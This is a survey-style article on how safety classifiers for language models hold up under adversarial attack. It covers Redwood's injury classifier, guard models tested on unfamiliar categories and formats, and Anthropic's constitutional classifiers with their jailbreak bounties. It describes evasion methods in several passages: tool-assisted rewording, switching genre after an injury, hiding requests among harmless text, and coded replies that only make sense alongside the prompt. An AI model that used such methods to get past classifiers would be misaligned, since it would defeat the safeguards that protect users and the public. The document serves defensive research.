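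Flagrant failures remained. In September 2022 Ziegler, posting on the forum LessWrong as dmz, reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He reported that a member of the team needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Contractors had needed 26 minutes on average to find any failure, so a flagrant one took this researcher only about one and a half times as long. One success does not establish an average, but the original paper reports that a researcher got a very similar death past the filter after about an hour.

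Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog article about the project, gives further examples. A stabbing in the face scored 0.03%, and a man letting flames "lap at his flesh" scored 0.1%. Several of the snippets opened tenderly, described an injury briefly and explicitly, and then switched to text from a different genre, such as advertising.

These failures differ from another in the article, in which a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. To catch that one, a classifier has to infer what happens next. A snippet that says a man died instantly requires no such inference. The baseline's training data contained over 16,000 injurious snippets, very probably including plain statements of death, but the classifier had evidently not learned that such a statement counts as injurious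 whatever surrounds it. The threat classifier described earlier had a similar weakness with familiar phrases in new contexts.

Much of the shortage of flagrant examples came from the team's instructions to contractors, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. An easy way to do that is to make the injury vaguer, so the classifier was trained on thousands of examples near the edge of the definition of injury and few of obvious injuries in misleading surroundings.

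### What did the classifier learn from the attacks?

dmz reports a further check that makes the improvement look shallow. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted snippets safe. About two thirds of those snippets were injurious, so it must have missed at least 98% of the injurious ones. Yet at its actual threshold of 0.18%, it caught nearly all the injurious snippets in held-out data of the types it had trained on. Nearly all of these snippets must therefore have scored somewhere between 0.18% and 50%. Training had moved their scores far enough to cross a very low threshold, but the classifier still rated almost all of them more likely harmless than injurious.

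dmz attributes this to a small model that could not learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Showing it the examples more often did not help. The team had tried including them three to five times over, with almost no effect, much as repeating the newest data had failed to improve the fourth hate-speech classifier.

dmz also suspects that the classifier had learned to recognise the attacks more than the injuries. The tool suggested unusual word choices, and contractors reused a few simple tactics, so the adversarial snippets may have shared telltale signs. A classifier can raise its score whenever it detects those signs, without getting any better at recognising injuries in other text. It would then do well against new attacks by people using the same methods, and no better on ordinary stories or against someone with a different approach.

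This fits the main results, in which attacks took longer, performance on ordinary stories stayed the same, and a researcher with different tactics soon found a flagrant failure. It also resembles the hate-speech study, where a classifier did worse on entries by annotators whose work was not in its training data.

Attacks written without the tool also took twice as long, so the signs must include more than the tool's word choices. They could include the contractors' own writing habits, because the training data contained their unaided writing. The 50% check also limits how well the classifier can have learned the signs. Most of the tool-assisted training snippets were injurious (62% according to the paper, 79% according to dmz), so a classifier that reliably recognised the style would have scored such snippets well above 50%. At most, it had become slightly more likely to flag text in that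 style, which was enough at such a low threshold.

A direct test would be to have contractors use the same tool to rewrite harmless snippets, keeping them harmless. If the retrained classifier rejected these rewrites more often than the baseline did, but rejected ordinary harmless snippets at the same rate as the baseline, it would have learned the style of the rewrites.

### Proposed remedies

The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted snippets, so contractors could keep using a tactic that worked. dmz proposes many small batches, with retraining after each. The classifier would soon catch snippets with telltale signs, so contractors would have to produce failures that look like ordinary stories. Training on those should help with ordinary stories too. The twenty-round experiment on ten passages somewhat supports this idea, but the hate-speech classifiers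 levelled off after their third version.

Another proposal is to pay contractors for flagrant failures instead of low scores. This would address the gap that matters most, but the examples would be expensive. At 40 minutes each, 4,904 examples, the same number as the tool-assisted snippets, would take almost 3,300 hours to collect. Frequent retraining might reduce the number needed, because contractors would waste less time on repeats.

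Ziegler also told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad. He thought they should have tested the classifier on a narrow set of clear injuries and trained it to reject a wider set, leaving a margin of safety between the two. Many of the borderline cases in which contractors fooled the classifier would then not have counted as failures, though the exploding eyes still would have.

Automating the attacks proved difficult. The team trained a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but it often found false alarms instead of misses, and its snippets were too similar. Redwood Research had argued in its first account that such an attacker should not work in principle. If a model with the same background knowledge as the classifier could reliably write injurious text that the classifier missed, the classifier should have been able to learn from that knowledge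 to recognise such text. Filan objected that people would label the attacker's output, which adds information. Ziegler conceded that the argument was overstated and that an attacker could help find examples worth labelling.

### Was it a negative result?

The team revised its assessment during 2022. Its first account presented the work as progress, but the team later added a note calling the tone "overly positive". In the reassessment, dmz writes that the project fell well short of its goal but did not demonstrate a negative result, because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. On this view, the project is evidence that a team making many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness, but it provides little evidence about what better execution could achieve.

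That is a fair claim about what is possible. The project did not try frequent retraining, flagrant examples or a larger classifier, so it can't show that they fail. But developers of safety classifiers also work with limited budgets, contractors who repeat themselves and definitions that leave borderline cases unclear. Redwood had an unusually simple task and more than 100 labellers, and could reject a quarter of harmless text. Three rounds under those conditions doubled attack time, which is a discouraging guide to what a similar effort would achieve on a broader range of harms.

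Oliver Habryka made a related criticism in a comment on Redwood Research's first account. Habryka had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and noted that the first doubling is probably the easiest. Ziegler replied that the classifier was still robust compared with most models, and guessed that a person without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. Ziegler also thought the tool made attacks about ten times faster. If so, the failure that took 40 minutes to find with the tool would have taken nearly seven hours without it, which fits Ziegler's first guess. The measured speed-up was only 1.5 to 1.7 times, but it came from contractors who were mostly finding borderline failures.

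Classifier size is the hardest factor to judge. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to do substantially better, because many failures came from limited understanding. But they expected the basic situation to stay the same, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. dmz considered errors of understanding a distraction, because the project was meant to prepare for AI systems that cause harm through competence. A developer of safety classifiers has no reason to set these errors aside, since a harmful message that gets through does the same damage whatever caused the miss.

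Another commenter, Quintin Pope, tried the snippet with the exploding eyes on GPT-3, which is hundreds of times larger than Redwood's classifier. GPT-3 got it wrong when he asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it correctly identified the death when he told it to go through the text one sentence at a time. A slightly different instruction to reason step by step often produced confused answers.

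Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, replied that a different model's success on this snippet was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. He said the important question was how easily someone with the same tools could find a failure of the new model. Pope answered that reasoning had made the difference, because GPT-3 had also failed until it reasoned through the text. Both points can be right. Reasoning fixed this failure and size alone did not, but a single snippet does not show how long a model that reasons would withstand an attack designed for it.

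## Do classifiers recognise harm categories absent from their training data?

The rounds of curation described so far mostly tested classifiers on new wording and occasionally on new kinds of harm. Researchers can simulate a new harm category by removing one from the training data, then measure how much of it the classifier still catches. Few have done this, so most of the evidence comes from less direct tests on unfamiliar datasets, formats and policies.

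### Leaving a category out

In the most direct test, described earlier, Islam and Surdeanu removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data, and F1 fell sharply only for copyright violations.

Islam and Surdeanu describe the topic labels as belonging to unsafe prompts, so each F1 score probably covers harmful prompts alone. If so, precision is 100% and recall equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which means that removing the topics from the training data raised the miss rate from 18% to 20% for fraud and from 23% to 55% for copyright. The copyright scores would fit a test of only 31 prompts, of which the classifier caught 24 before the removal and 14 after, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

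As with disinformation, the classifier's performance on violence and fraud probably held up because they resemble topics that stayed in the training data, in their case hate speech and cyberattacks. If so, three of the four tests were closer to testing new kinds of harm within familiar categories than to testing new categories, and the classifier did badly on the one topic that didn't closely resemble anything in the training data.

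Islam and Surdeanu give no false alarm rate for the version trained without the four topics, so it may have kept its recall by flagging more prompts of every kind. The version trained with those topics flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

*SafeVision* (2025) describes a test of an image classifier on eight categories that its training set did not cover, including gambling, guns and cults. The classifier did about as well as general models that accept images, such as GPT-4o, and much better than two other specialised image classifiers. But every model received a written policy and four worked examples, so the test covered only harms that someone had already identified.

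### Unfamiliar sources and definitions

More often, researchers train a classifier on some datasets and test it on others. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a benchmark called GuardZoo for this purpose. Its 32,460 samples, about half of them unsafe, come from nine existing datasets. The samples include chats as well as logs of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a web browser). Three language models labelled every sample under a scheme of 15 unsafe categories, and people settled the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed.

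Without further training, Llama Guard 3 got 70% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions right, though flagging everything as unsafe would have got nearly 60% right. Its average F1 across GuardZoo's 15 categories was only 3.9, at least partly because its own categories are different. A classifier can therefore flag some harms that it can't place in a category.

Mo and colleagues then trained several guard models on data from seven of the nine sources and held out all 6,663 samples from the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. RouteGuard is their own system, and ShieldGemma is a guard model from Google. The last column is an estimate from the published scores, calculated as the number of errors × F1 ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)).

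| Classifier | F1 on familiar sources | F1 on held-out sources | Accuracy on held-out sources | Harmful held-out samples caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.3 | 36.9 | 81.5% | about 360 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 90.5 | 66.1 | 84.8% | about 990 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 90.9 | 65.6 | 83.9% | about 1,030 |
| RouteGuard, largest version | 91.5 | 66.3 | 87.1% | about 850 |

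Much of the fall in F1 may come from harmful samples being rarer in the held-out sources, which lowers precision. This rarity can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Qwen3Guard caught about a third as many harmful samples as ShieldGemma. RouteGuard was the most accurate because it raised roughly 300 fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3, although it also caught fewer harmful samples.

The paper gives no false alarm rates, but RouteGuard's scores and the benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe samples imply that RouteGuard flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the safe samples from familiar sources. The held-out sources mostly contain the same categories of harm, so they test new wording and perhaps new kinds of harm.

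Changing the definitions of harm is another way to make a test less familiar. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested existing guard models against the published rules of real platforms. Under Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The paper suggests that developers have under-represented some risks. This fits the gap between the two scores, since hate speech appears in nearly every training set.

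### A specialist for each new threat

RouteGuard is meant to be easier to extend to new threats. For each conversation, a router selects which of five specialised classifiers to run, if any. The classifiers cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each is a small guard model that lists violations in its own area, and the system combines the lists.

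When a new threat appears, the developer trains another specialist on labelled examples, leaves the existing specialists unchanged and updates the router. Mo and colleagues simulated the arrival of new threats by introducing the five areas one after another, and used 20% of the data from every area to update the router. RouteGuard retained more of its ability to identify older categories than single models did when trained on the areas in sequence.

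This method can learn a new category without forgetting the old ones, but only after somebody has collected examples. It may make an unlabelled category easier to miss. Mo and colleagues trained each specialist to report nothing when a harm belongs to another specialist's area, and the system treats an input as safe if no specialist reports anything. A new category would get through unless the router sent it to a specialist and that specialist misclassified it as one of its own harms. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on held-out sources do not cover rapidly emerging types of threat.

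### From chats to agents

A familiar harm can also appear in a new format. For example, a user might ask a chatbot directly to leak private data, or the leak might appear only as one step in an agent's log. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to recognise the same harm in both formats.

A language model rewrote each of 1,000 cases from public chat datasets as a longer conversation, as agent logs and as logs of several agents working together, which gave about 8,500 training inputs. A contrastive objective pushed the classifier's internal representations of different versions of the same case closer together. Another lowered the classifier's confidence on one version when it was higher than its results on the other versions justified. The table shows F1 on three benchmarks with formats or policies that were not in the training data.

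| Model | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a policy) | DynaBench (interactions with custom rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard, trained from that model | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard without the contrastive objective | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| UniGuard without single-agent logs | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

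The original guard model evidently missed nearly all the harm in agent logs, though it did well on chats. Training on 1,000 rewritten cases corrected much of this weakness, and F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points on average. However, the model had already trained on synthetic agent logs. Even the version trained without single-agent logs used multi-agent ones, so no result in the table shows pure transfer from chats to agents.

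Pham and colleagues report F1 scores but not false alarm rates. On a test set that is half unsafe, a classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7, so an F1 score in the mid-60s is not enough to show that a classifier can separate safe from unsafe logs. Pham and colleagues explicitly make no claim about new safety domains. UniGuard's gains are on familiar harms in new formats, which is closer to handling new wording than to recognising a new category of harm.

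### Asking a general model

Developers could also skip the specialised training and ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared the two approaches on a benchmark called BELLS. It includes 330 harmless prompts and 330 plainly harmful ones, 30 in each of 11 categories. The general models received a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign.

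The columns for plain and disguised prompts appear to be swapped in the paper's summary table, so the averages below are calculated from the paper's scores for individual categories.

| System | Plainly harmful prompts caught | Caught in the "expert advice" category | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 20% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 3% | 0.7% |
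| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt) | 86% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 43% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63% | 47% | not given |
| LangKit | 23% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 1% | 0% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard and LLM Guard did so badly on openly harmful prompts because they look mainly for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt disguised to get round a model's safeguards. If the columns are indeed swapped, LLM Guard caught 80% of disguised harmful prompts and Prompt Guard 55%.

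Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 are fairer comparisons, and they also caught fewer of the prompts than the general models. The general models did better across a broad range of categories. GPT-4 caught at least 70% of the prompts in every category except expert advice, where both Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 did better than any general model. Requests for professional advice aren't ordinarily considered harmful, so a model given only the word "harmful" as guidance is less likely to flag them. General knowledge seems to cover harms that most people would recognise, but not those that depend on a developer's own rules.

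Mariaccia and colleagues used GPT-4 to help label the prompts, which may have favoured GPT-4 in the comparison. They ran the tests in early 2025, so the models they tested are now old. Outsiders don't know what data the commercial classifiers were trained on, so it's unclear which harm categories were absent from it.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A policy-reading classifier combines a general model's knowledge with rules that a developer writes in ordinary language. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each reasons through the policy step by step before giving a label, and developers can read the reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the underlying tool by rewarding consistent judgments on policy-labelling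 tasks.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can cover a new harm by adding a paragraph to the policy, without retraining. OpenAI recommends this approach in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* for developers who lack enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, and gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. Policies therefore suit the period when a threat is new, and retraining becomes more attractive once developers have enough labelled samples.

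Unfamiliar policies are still difficult. On OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, the larger model was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty, and models had to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. The easiest policies contain separate rules, the next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level rewrites everything in terms of invented concepts. The table shows how often each model got the whole list right.

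| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scores understate how accurately models judge individual rules, because one error makes the whole list count as wrong. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors. It would get all 16 rules of an average easy policy right in 52% of cases, and all 29 at the next level in 31%. GPT-5.5 scores close to both figures, so the larger number of rules could explain most of its drop between these levels. But the same model would get all 33 rules at the hardest level right in 26% of cases, twice GPT-5.5's score.

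gpt-oss-safeguard-120b coped much better when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already selected. Its main weakness on ordinary rules was therefore working through a long policy. On invented concepts, both models did badly either way. They seem to rely on already knowing what a rule is about, although few real harms would be as alien as these. One common error was to match keywords, for example by treating a statement the chatbot had negated as one it endorsed, much as older classifiers did on HateCheck.

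Training on policies can help classifiers handle long ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its largest model found the exact set of broken rules in 77% of cases when the policy had 51 to 100 rules. The model scored 71% on DynaBench, which has a different set of rules, though the paper cautions that this evaluation does not establish transfer without training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests more directly whether image classifiers follow the policy. It pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite decisions, so a model that ignores the policy must get one wrong. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that earlier image benchmarks typically used a single fixed policy.

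A classifier that reads a policy still needs someone to describe the harm. *PolicyGuard* (2026) is a system that checks coding agents for leaks of confidential information. With its full policy, the model classified 96.8% of 927 test prompts correctly, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. With a one-line instruction, accuracy fell to 64.6% and the false alarm rate to 1.6%, so the shorter text mostly led to more misses. Replacing the policy with irrelevant text gave 61.4% accuracy and a 13.8% false alarm rate. The one-line instruction still named the general task, so accuracy could be even lower for a harm that nobody had thought of.

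### Can a program supply the missing category?

If a program could find unfamiliar harms by itself, developers could write policies or collect examples before anyone exploited those harms. Lal and colleagues tested whether programs could do this, using five types of toxic comment: identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit remarks. They held out one type at a time and gave each program 25 toxic comments of the other types to rewrite.

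The study measured adversarial success, the share of rewritten comments that fool the classifier (Google's Perspective API), and dimensional diversity, the share that belong to the held-out type. A program needs to score well on both. When the held-out type is threats, for example, it has to write threats that the classifier misses.

Discover-Adapt, the paper's own method, asks a language model to name kinds of toxicity and rewrite a comment to include one. When identity attacks were the held-out type, 21.6% of its comments fooled the classifier, 26.0% were identity attacks, and 5.0% met both conditions. Another method fooled the classifier with 57% of its comments, but only 4% were identity attacks and none met both conditions. The highest share meeting both conditions for any type was 5.4%, which an older program achieved when threats were held out.

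Even 5% may be too high. Lal and colleagues used a language model to classify each comment by type, and it was right only 76% to 86% of the time. According to its labels, 18% of comments became threats after a program merely swapped words for synonyms, which seems unlikely. But PaLM 2, the language model that wrote the comments, is far weaker than current ones, so a new test might produce a much higher figure.

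Also, the held-out types were new only to the program that searched for them. Lal and colleagues did not retrain Perspective, and all five types are well-known forms of toxicity. Their experiment therefore measures how well programs explore and does not show whether a classifier recognises a category it never trained on.

*ProGuard* reports a later test of whether models can identify a gap in a list of harms. The researchers randomly removed half the categories from each benchmark's list. A model then had to decide whether a piece of unsafe content fitted any remaining category and, if not, name the missing one. The 7-billion-parameter version of ProGuard was much better than the other models tested at detecting content that fitted no remaining category, though the task remained hard. Results were better for naming the missing category, where even the 3-billion-parameter version came close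 to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A developer could use such a name to draft a policy or to generate training examples from written rules. But the test supplied content already known to be unsafe. In practice, something has to flag the content before a model can name what is wrong with it, so harms missed at that first step would not be named.

### How much comes from curation?

Three scores on a harm category would separate the effect of curation from that of general knowledge: the untrained model's score, its score after training on other categories, and its score after training on all of them. The difference between the first and second scores shows how much labelled examples of known harms help with an unseen one, and the difference between the second and third shows how much examples of the new harm add. Islam and Surdeanu measured only the second and third scores.

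In OpenAI's figures, policy training raised gpt-oss-120b's F1 from 80.4 to 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 76.7 to 79.3 on ToxicChat. The smaller model gained about four points on each. Most of the performance therefore existed before the policy training, but both datasets are public and cover familiar harms. A model without that training might do much worse on an obscure harm.

The amount of data needed also suggests that curation mostly teaches a model how to apply what it already knows. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes guard models trained on written reasoning about WildGuardMix examples. Their performance rose quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and improved little beyond 5,000. A few thousand examples can hardly teach a model what fraud or violence is, but they can teach it what its developers count as a violation.

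Further training can also make a classifier worse on unfamiliar material. In Pham and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 74.7 on ToxicChat and 78.8 on OpenAI's dataset as released. After Mo and colleagues trained a much larger version on seven other sources, it scored 36.9 on the two datasets combined. They had relabelled the samples, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the training narrowed what the model flags.

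The choice of training data has a particularly clear effect on false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same small model on two datasets, and its false alarm rate on XSTest was 40.0% with Aegis and 5.6% with WildGuardMix. A high score on harmful content can hide a high false alarm rate. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier missed only 1.8% of unsafe examples on a content-safety test and was 85.2% accurate overall, but flagged 54.3% of the safe examples. Those figures imply that only about a quarter of the test examples were safe. At that rate, the classifier would flag more than half of all messages in ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is safe.

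## What has repeated repair done for the classifiers that guard deployed models?

Anthropic has described several versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models, starting with a research prototype in January 2025. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking these versions, and Anthropic has published how often the attacks succeeded and much of what it changed afterwards. Some repairs added training data, while others changed the input the classifiers received, which fixed failures that extra data alone could not.

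### From written rules to training data

The 2025 system starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or producing the most restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of household products and school chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the team turned such rules into labelled examples:

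1. A language model with no training to refuse harmful requests wrote prompts for every category in the constitution, forbidden and allowed.
2. It then wrote harmful and harmless replies, and a second model removed any accidental refusals.
3. The team varied these examples by translating them, rewording them or disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, sometimes combining several changes.
4. For some versions, the team added automated red-teaming. A language model read descriptions of known techniques and wrote new attacks.

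The team trained one classifier to judge the user's prompt and another to judge the reply as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through.

Developers can start using this method without a collection of real misuse, and they can revise the rules as well as the examples. In early experiments, they looked for harmless topics that the previous classifier had wrongly blocked, added them to the list of allowed content and retrained, which reduced false alarms. Examples written from the allowed categories also improved the classifiers' ability to block jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that seldom flags harmless text can use a lower threshold for blocking.

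Automated red-teaming improved the prototype, but the team left it out of the next system because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to forbidden content, which made the labels unreliable. Classifiers generally blocked more jailbreaks when the team used a larger model, more training data or more ways of varying the examples.

### New attempts at a known harm

To test the second system, the team combined jailbreak techniques into thousands of attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. It held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from the training data. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. Claude refused over 95% of the held-out attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

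The 95% may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the classifiers' thresholds using its collection of jailbreak attempts. The classifier that judged replies even did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones, for which the paper offers two explanations. The team held out attempts with unfamiliar prompts, but the replies to them were not necessarily unfamiliar. Unusual techniques also tended to make the guarded model's replies worse, and the classifier may have flagged those replies because they were odd.

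Even so, this is strong evidence that a classifier can handle new wording. It is not evidence about new categories of harm, because every attempt sought information about chemical weapons, which the constitution already covered. To teach the classifiers to block only chemical weapons, the team included phishing scams and ransomware in the list of "harmless" content. When the team removed such examples, performance fell.

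The starting model had a similar effect. Classifiers built on a model already trained to avoid harm did worse than those built on a model without that training. The team suspects that the earlier training had given the model a broader idea of harm, which conflicted with the classifiers' narrow definition. That broader idea may still help a classifier recognise harms nobody listed. Anthropic accepts the narrow definition because Claude's own training to refuse harmful requests is supposed to handle much of what the classifiers don't cover. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers covered only biological weapons when the company first deployed them, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

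People who can adapt their attacks are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Like Redwood's injury classifier, it was reliable partly because it rejected so much harmless text.

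At least 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions, but only four succeeded on the hardest. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading instead of getting dangerous answers past the classifiers.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic challenged people to get a model guarded by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, nobody succeeded with all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another 335 people got past at least the first question. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could have retrained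 them once it noticed a successful technique.

### Retraining on a few observed failures

Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) had already tested how much a classifier can learn from a few failures. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by the classifier Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and had another language model generate up to 1,000 similar ones aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts.

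Retraining cut the success rate of new attempts by 99.6% when they used the same strategies in familiar forms, and by 93.6% when they used unfamiliar variants. The variants changed a known strategy in ways an attacker might try after a repair, so both results concern new wording of known strategies.

Most of the improvement came from the generated attacks. When the team retrained on the observed examples alone, duplicated to fill out the training set, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 generated attacks per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Repeating the newest failures had also done little to improve the hate-speech and injury classifiers. A simpler defence, which searched for text patterns typical of the observed attacks, worked nearly as well as retraining against familiar attacks but much worse against the variants. A defence can therefore score well on familiar attacks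 even if what it has learned is very narrow.

Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before, so its improvement did not come simply from flagging more text. But they measured refusals on harmless prompts from the same public collection they had used in retraining. As they acknowledge, this probably made the false alarm rate look lower than it would be on other traffic.

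Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It generated variations on attacks from the first half of the period, retrained a classifier on them and tested it on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the data by date is more realistic than splitting it at random, because the test contains only later attacks. But the test may overstate how well the classifier would handle attacks from new people, because many of the same people probably contributed to both halves and they worked from a short list of questions.

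The repair also raised the false-alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had started to block more biology in general, and expects that harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers had a similar weakness. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder one. Among classifiers that blocked jailbreaks equally well, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on such questions.

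The main advantage of retraining is speed. Anthropic says it can build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deployment can take days. It expects to complete many such repairs within 1 to 10 days, compared with weeks or months for a design change. In 2025 it forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It based this forecast partly on the speed of repairs and on how hard such jailbreaks had been to find.

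Repair also depends on someone noticing the failure. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check would identify every successful attack. They warn that rapid repair may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do serious damage, because the repair comes too late. Rapid repair works better where misuse requires a long series of answers, which Anthropic believes is usually true of the weapons that concern it most.

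In 2026, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't indicate how well the classifier handles others.

The other concerned a false alarm. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's safety filters shortly after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may have retrained the classifier, changed a threshold or made an exception. These are hard to tell apart from outside, but only retraining is likely to have taught the classifier anything about similar questions.

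### A failure that more data could not fix

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further red-teaming exposed in the 2025 design. Some attackers hid a harmful request among harmless material, and the classifier that checked prompts missed it. Others got the model to disguise its reply, and some of these replies made sense only alongside the prompt, which the classifier that checked replies was not given.

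More training data would not solve the second problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 exchanges contain the same reply, and the prompt makes it harmful in five of them. A classifier that sees only the reply must give all 1,000 the same score, so depending on the threshold, it either misses all five harmful exchanges or flags all 995 harmless ones too. A million more labelled examples would only help it estimate more precisely that the reply is harmful 0.5% of the time. Real disguised replies are rarely identical to innocent ones, so the problem is usually less severe, but the classifier still lacks information it needs.

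The team partly remedied this in the 2025 system by training the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code or otherwise make the reply impossible to understand without the prompt. This used training data to address a problem in the system's design. The classifier had to judge a prompt before there was a reply to show whether the request was dangerous, so it risked blocking harmless puzzles and codes too.

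The 2026 team instead used a single "exchange classifier", which judges the reply in light of the prompt. It needed no special training. The team took the classifier it had already trained to judge prompts and gave it the replies as well. The existing training data was evidently enough for the classifier to use the extra context.

To judge which kind of repair a failure needs, a developer can ask whether a careful person, seeing only what the classifier sees, could label the example correctly. Anyone could tell that Redwood's snippet about exploding eyes describes an injury, so better examples or a larger model might have fixed that miss. Nobody could reliably judge a coded reply without the prompt. The same was true of the replies in Dinan and colleagues' last experiment that were insulting only in context. In such cases, the developer has to give the classifier more information.

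More examples or more context will not fix some failures. If the constitution omits a harm, a person can understand a text perfectly and still label it harmless under the rules. The developer then has to add a rule before generating data, or add it to the policy if the classifier reads one at use. In the first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that no change to the classifier would have fixed. The classifier had correctly flagged the replies, but the system went on to show up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words).

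The exchange classifier reads a whole conversation, but only one at a time. It can therefore miss a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking conversations, much as earlier classifiers could miss harm spread across the parts of a single conversation.

### How much did the new design help?

Anthropic tested the old design and three successors by offering rewards for jailbreaks. It recorded a serious failure when a technique got the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with scores at least half those of an unguarded model.

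| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
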